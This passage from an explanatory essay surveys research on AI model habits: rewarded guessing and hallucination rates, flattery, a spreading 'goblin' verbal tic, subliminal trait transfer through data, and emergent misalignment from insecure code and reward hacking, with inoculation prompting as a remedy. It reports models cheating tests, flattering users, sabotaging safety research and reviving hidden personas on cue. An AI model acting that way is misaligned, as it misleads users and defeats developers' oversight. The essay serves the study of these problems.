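from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so it pays to answer only when confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. At t = 0.75 it is 3, although the paper misprints it as 2. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure should keep quiet, because answering yields 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. One that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

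The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The honest one declines the other 40, while the guesser attempts all 40 and gets 4 right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Honest model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 60 | −44 |

Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its threshold, so that a model can answer more cautiously when the penalty for a mistake is higher. If the threshold is hidden, developers will argue about which one is fair, and no imperfect model can be best at all of them.

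They also think the penalty belongs in the tests that companies already compete on, not in a separate test of hallucination. They contrast guessing with the habit of starting answers with "Certainly". One test is enough to remove that habit, because the opening word hardly affects any other score. But a developer who stops a model from guessing loses points on nearly every test that buyers look at. A trait is therefore much harder to design out if it helps with everything else.

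Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under both scoring rules, so they offer an argument about incentives, not an experiment. Mehul Damani and colleagues, whom they cite, ran something closer to that experiment in 2025. They combined the usual right-or-wrong reward with a score for how well a model's stated confidence matched its results. The stated confidence became more accurate without the model getting fewer answers right. This is fairly direct evidence that a designer can improve a model by changing the reward.

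### Guessing in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis tracks guessing with a quiz that models must answer without looking anything up. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the quiz in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the current version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. The firm calculates a model's "hallucination rate" by dividing its wrong answers by all the questions it failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part.

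| Model | Reasoning effort | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The firm published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Both 4% figures come from its December leaderboard.

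Gemini 4 Carbon guessed nearly three times as often at high effort as at medium. Perhaps a model that reasons for longer finds more candidate answers and becomes too confident in one. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic ran at maximum effort, which may explain part of the gap between them and Google's, though the effect would have to be very large to explain all of it.

The rate is also biased against models with broader knowledge. Suppose a model answers when its confidence is 90% and declines when it is 20%. If its confidence is 90% on 700 of 1,000 questions and 20% on the rest, it gets 70 wrong and declines 300, a rate of 70/370, or 19%. If a model with broader knowledge follows the same sensible rule but has 90% confidence on 950 questions, it gets 95 wrong and declines 50, a rate of 95/145, or 66%, so it seems to guess more than three times as often.

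Claude Fable 5.2 is a real case of this kind. At maximum effort it had the highest accuracy on the December leaderboard, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. So it got only about 12% of the questions wrong. But it declined or only partly answered about 9%, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%, nearly as bad as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

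### What produced the differences

Changes between successive models suggest that companies can reduce guessing quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% comes from the newer, harder set of questions, so it doesn't show that guessing rose again. Earlier in the year, Google's rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

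Artificial Analysis doesn't identify the cause of these changes. More knowledge can't explain much of OpenAI's improvement, because its accuracy rose by only 4 points and, as the example above shows, knowing more tends to raise the hallucination rate. A change in what post-training rewards is more likely, though only the companies could confirm it. The differences between companies also change over time. When the quiz first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's strong positions mainly to accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google then took first place mainly through accuracy, despite frequent hallucination. A year later, Google's models had some of the lowest hallucination rates.

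A low guessing rate is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, achieved by a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. It is harder for a model to decline only the questions it would get wrong. If it withholds 100 answers at 60% confidence, about 60 of them would have been right. Artificial Analysis remarked that GPT-6 Astra had cut its guessing without losing accuracy, "unlike some models", so others have evidently become less accurate when they cut theirs.

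Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a cautious model gets 55% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4%, which means it answers just under 2% of all questions wrongly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the cautious model scores 53. If a wrong answer loses nine points, Fable scores about −29 and the cautious model about 39. The cautious model scores higher once a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. Fable is therefore probably the better choice for pub quiz practice, but not for checking drug doses, unless the user can get it to decline more questions.

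### Knowledge or incentive

The tests that companies compete on have begun to change. Artificial Analysis ranks models by an overall index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists accuracy on the quiz as 10% of the index and a low hallucination rate as 5%, up from 8% and 4% in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm also runs a test of legal work that gives no credit to a document containing a serious hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. But several other tests in the index still treat a wrong answer the same as no answer.

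A penalty can create an odd incentive of its own. Take a model with results like Fable's: out of 1,000 questions, 790 right, 120 wrong and 90 declined. The quiz adds

10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 120/210) = 10.04

points to its index. If the model learns ten of the answers it used to decline, this becomes 10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 120/200) = 10.00. The model knows more, has made no new mistakes, and scores slightly lower, because the same 120 mistakes are now a larger share of its failures. The rule that Kalai and colleagues propose avoids this, since a right answer always earns a point there.

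For guessing, then, the main remaining obstacle is incentive. Models will always lack some facts, but they can still answer "I don't know", and Google's recent models show that a capable system can do so most of the time. Kalai and colleagues also cite research that found signals of uncertainty inside models, so at least some of the necessary information is there. A model can't perfectly distinguish a shaky memory from a sound one, but better training on confidence should help. Searching the web helps too, but if the search finds nothing, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

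Flattery is also mostly a matter of incentive, as the misattributed poems suggest, but the incentive is harder to change. A user's account of a quarrel with a sister doesn't come with an answer key, as a quiz does, so somebody has to decide whether the user deserves agreement before a reward can depend on it. Automatic judges can do this fairly well. In one check, the grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. But users like flattery, as OpenAI's trial showed, whereas nobody wants a wrong date of birth. A company that makes its assistant more frank may therefore lose users to one that doesn't.

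A scoring rule that never penalises "I don't know" could discourage guessing but hide some flattery. "I don't know" is the honest answer when a user asks for a stranger's birthday, but when a user insists that vaccines cause autism, a model can say it to avoid an argument. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count a failure to challenge such a claim as inappropriate agreement, so a developer who adopts the rule would also need a test like theirs.

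## Habits that spread beyond the task that rewarded them

Flattery and guessing persist partly because they raise scores that companies care about. No such score depends on mentioning goblins, so when OpenAI's models began to do so for no good reason, the company could remove the cause without giving anything up. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for that cause.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its responses asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming, but GPT-5.4 used such words even more.

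A second investigation found that 66.7% of ChatGPT's goblin mentions were in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality instructed to use playful language. These responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as common in them as in other responses.

An instruction to be playful might explain some of that, but not why the number kept growing. OpenAI therefore examined its reinforcement learning by comparing answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same problem that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by these words would have done so in about half.

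OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. The habit had spread, much as hens bred for eggs came to peck each other more.

### How the goblins outlived their cause

Developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for later training. If the reward has made the model mention goblins more often, some of those examples will mention goblins, and the next model will learn to do the same before it receives any reward.

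Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward quadruples the share of answers that mention goblins in each generation of models. If the share starts at 0.1%, the first generation ends at 0.4%. The second learns from those answers, so it starts at 0.4% and ends at 1.6%. If the developer then removes the reward, the third generation still starts at 1.6% rather than 0.1%, because it learns from the second generation's answers.

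Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its training examples contained many goblins and gremlins, and a surprising number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

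For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to simply suppressing the habit with an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of the listed creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who want the goblins back.

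Retiring the Nerdy personality was also closer to suppression than it looks, because giving every Nerdy user ordinary responses would have cut goblin mentions by about two-thirds without any change to the model.

Once OpenAI knew the cause, it knew which of its many training signals to remove and that it should also clean the data. This didn't help with a model that had already learned the habit. By then the habit was also being copied through training data, so removing the reward alone would probably not have been enough for the next model either. The evidence for the cause is good but circumstantial, because OpenAI doesn't describe training two otherwise identical models with and without the reward. Its April account also doesn't include a model trained entirely after the repair, which would be the real test of whether the habit is gone.

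### Traits that leave no trace in the text

A filter for creature words works only if the habit is in the words. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's trait from data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow the same procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
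2. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the cat. Cloud and colleagues got similar results when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

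Cloud and colleagues' explanation was that the teacher and student share a starting model. When two copies begin with the same internal settings, a change that gives one a preference for cats also slightly alters the numbers it generates, in a way specific to that model. The easiest way for the other copy to reproduce those numbers is to make a similar change, which gives it the same preference. In their tests, the trait didn't pass between models that had started from different settings.

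Telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student's activity shifted in much the same direction as it trained on the teacher's numbers. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student. Removing it from a trained student reduced the behaviour by more than half. Preferences for four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) couldn't be passed on at all, and pushing the model in the corresponding directions didn't change its preferences either. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, which would explain why another kind of student model learns so little.

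Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. They found it only with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model, and it depended heavily on the standing instructions. One student trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT named the wolf in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same instructions. With no instructions, it did so in 13.0%, not far above the 8.9% of an untrained model. The channel is therefore unreliable, but a developer who tested the student under different instructions would have missed its preference for wolves.

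Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion using much smaller models. They found the effect without LoRA, and also between models with different starting points. They measured how often a student's preference for an animal exceeded that of all the comparison students, whose teacher had no such preference, and how large the gain was in those cases.

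| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting settings, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting settings and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

Subliminal learning doesn't strictly require a shared starting model, but the effect is usually tiny without one. The claim that it is only a product of LoRA seems too strong, although a preference for bears in a very small model is weak evidence about the habits of a large one.

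### What a filter can't remove

Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues measured these frequencies for a biased teacher, then replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random draws at the same frequencies. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. A filter that reads one example at a time can't detect this, because the preference is in the statistics of the whole collection and no single list looks suspicious.

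Sometimes there is no teacher's text to filter. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains only on its own answers, and a judge model with a hidden trait scores each answer. The trait can still reach the student solely through how the judge ranks its answers. A developer who uses such a judge would therefore have to examine the judge itself as well as the training data.

A developer also cannot count on the trait fading as each model trains the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains of models and found that a trait that reached the first student weakened only slowly after that.

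Nobody has shown that the fondness for goblins spread in this way, and ordinary copying explains it well enough. But OpenAI's filter removed only examples containing creature words, and presumably kept other examples by the same models. If those models were closely related to the one in training, the remaining examples could in principle still have passed on some of the fondness. A more thorough repair would discard everything the affected model wrote, or use examples from an unrelated model. That would be a lot of effort to remove goblins, but it might be justified for a habit of deceit.

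### From bad code to bad character

The goblin habit spread from one style of conversation to others without changing into a different habit. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a narrow bad habit can turn into much worse ones. They trained a model on coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work.

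Betley's team also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. These models didn't become broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the code alone can't have caused the misalignment. The important factor seems to be what the code implies about whoever wrote it. A model that learns to slip flaws into a stranger's program may also be learning to play someone who would do that, and such a person might well give bad medical advice.

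The implied character doesn't have to be wicked. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and found some emergent misalignment there too. If training on harmless answers like these can cause misalignment, a developer can't prevent it just by deleting harmful examples.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning, which is closer to how companies train models. Models that learned to cheat on Anthropic's own coding tasks, by passing the tests without solving the problem, also began to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, for example by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research (recounted in Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The training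 rewarded passing the tests, even by cheating, but did not reward any of this other misbehavior.

Other groups have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models. The models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but the wider misconduct appeared in only some runs. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b until both cheated frequently, including on tasks unlike those in training, and found essentially no wider misconduct. When they tried to provoke it by telling one model during training that cheating was a clear sign of a broken, misaligned AI, the model kept cheating but its behavior did not otherwise change.

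Both models did become misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them on written examples of bad behaviour. One possible reason cheating didn't have this effect is that the tasks required many different tricks, so the models learned a set of techniques and not an identity as a cheat. Another is that models in the earlier experiments had read about the cheats beforehand, in instructions or documents, which may have encouraged them to see cheating as a single thing that bad characters do. Yudelson and Ivanov don't claim to know which is right, and they acknowledge that longer or better training might have changed the result. A developer who knows that cheating can spread still can't predict whether it will spread in a particular model.

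### Giving permission

If the harm comes from what bad behaviour implies, a developer might change what it implies without changing the behaviour itself. This is the idea behind inoculation prompting, which two groups published in October 2025. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour or describes it as acceptable, then removes the instruction once training ends.

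In a harmless example, Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally it would learn both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so the model had little to learn from the Spanish.

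In the simplest case of the proposed mechanism, the push that a training example gives a model is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigned to that answer. If the model would have written in Spanish only 2% of the time, the push is 0.98. If the added instruction raises that to 90%, the push is 0.10, about a tenth as strong. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this mechanism in *Inoculation Prompting*. Instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally worked better as inoculations, though the relationship was noisy.

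Inoculation greatly reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" had this effect in models trained on insecure code, on examples of cheating and on odd tastes. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3% in three models of the same size. Two of the three had gone through pretraining meant to make them behave better, as in the experiments with stories about AI. Without inoculation, all three were about equally prone to misalignment (6.6% to 7.3%), so the pretraining seems to have given little protection against this problem.

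Whether the original bad habit disappears depends on the kind of training. Wichers and colleagues trained models on written examples, and the inoculated models then solved coding problems properly instead of cheating. In reinforcement learning the cheating usually stays, probably because the model writes its own answers, and a model with permission to cheat will do so more often and get more reward for it. Tan and colleagues' models also kept writing insecure code, but the instruction in those experiments had targeted the evil character and not the code.

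The Nerdy personality looks a little like an accidental inoculation, because OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins only when the instructions asked for playful language. The habit still spread beyond those instructions, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest a reason. In their tests, an instruction worked only if it described the behaviour in question, and a request for playfulness doesn't describe mentioning goblins. Reusing model-written examples would have weakened the link further if OpenAI stored them without the Nerdy instructions.

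### What brings the behaviour back

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether inoculation removes the bad character or only ties it to certain cues. In their most striking case, they mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 harmless answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for the same answer format as those 90. The researchers then inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of the ten, the rate fell to 1% or less. But when the researchers put the instruction back, it rose to nearly 100%, well above the rate without inoculation. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, often made the models identify as Hitler again.

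A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and the persona returned only for instructions very close to the original. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on wording, and also on who wrote the training answers. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, restoring the inoculation produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, and milder cues produced none. When another model had written the training answers, restoring the inoculation produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning also uses a model's own answers, so it may suffer less from this problem than the Hitler case suggests.

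More ordinary remedies have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and good conversations. In standard tests, under 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the examples. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code, 25.0% were misaligned. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered that figure only to 22.3%. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked much better, lowering it to 0.41%, but that was still about ten times the rate without that format.

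Some of inoculation's apparent success may come from the way researchers measure it. They train with one instruction and test with another, and a model may tie what it learns to the training instruction. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes experiments in which irrelevant instructions, one of them apparently about a chess player, also reduced bad behaviour in later tests. Inoculation also sometimes suppressed traits the researchers wanted to keep. Varying the wording of the instruction across thousands of versions usually restored the good traits, but in most of the experiments it also brought back more of the bad ones.

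*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains what counts as a cue. Instructions brought a behaviour back most strongly when they put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity of wording or meaning predicted this less well, which makes it harder for a developer to list the dangerous phrases and block them.

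Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, try to make the behaviour unreachable. They replace the English instruction with an invented word that the model learns as a new symbol, then delete the symbol before release so that no user can type it. This worked on cheating, but they conclude that it hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. That may be enough for a company mainly worried about users triggering the behaviour.

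It failed on sycophancy, as ordinary inoculation tends to. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points out that when a user insists on a false answer, a model has to both refuse to agree and supply the right answer. In tests on greatest common divisors, inoculation rarely produced a real correction. The method removes a habit, but fixing sycophancy also requires teaching the model a better one.

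### Repairing the reward instead

Developers can use inoculation to work around a faulty reward, or they can fix the tests so that cheating no longer passes. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic's study found that preventing the cheating worked, as did inoculation and more varied safety training.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, compared the first two directly. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so only cheating could pass them, and then scored the model on other kinds of misconduct, such as framing a colleague. A second version of the tasks had no loopholes. They also tried a remedy of their own, training the model before the coding tasks on about 56,000 invented documents that described this kind of cheating as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses.

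| Training | Did the model learn to cheat? | Score for other misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Faulty tests, with inoculation | Yes | About as low as in models that never learned to cheat |
| Faulty tests, after the documents | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Tests without loopholes | No | Low |

Inoculation did about as well as repaired tests at preventing the wider misconduct, and did nothing about the cheating. The wording was blunt, and included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." (Not everyone has had this success. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.)

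The documents failed even though the model had accepted them by every direct measure. It spoke well of cheating, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating answers, but it then became more misaligned than a model that had never read them. Some of the extra misconduct predated the coding tasks, but the result held when the researchers excluded the test that accounted for most of it. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's link between cheating and misalignment instead of breaking it as they were meant to. In another experiment, documents that tied cheating to particular ethical opinions worked as intended, so it may be easier to give a model a new association than to override an old one.

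This complicates Anthropic's success with documents about how Claude should behave. Those documents described good conduct, which a model already has good reason to associate with a good character. Jose and Stastny tried to get their model to treat as acceptable something it had learned to treat as bad. Both remedies followed from a theory of the cause, but Jose and Stastny's made things worse, even though the model's stated beliefs suggested that it had worked.

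Repairing the tests is the better remedy where possible, because it also deals with the cheating itself. But the developer has to find every loophole that the model will find. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one set of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, and both of their models found one that did. Inoculation requires less knowledge, since a developer has to know that a model might cheat, as Wichers and colleagues stress, but not how. A sensible company would probably repair the loopholes it knows about and use inoculation to limit the damage from the rest, though a model trained this way may still cheat its customers.
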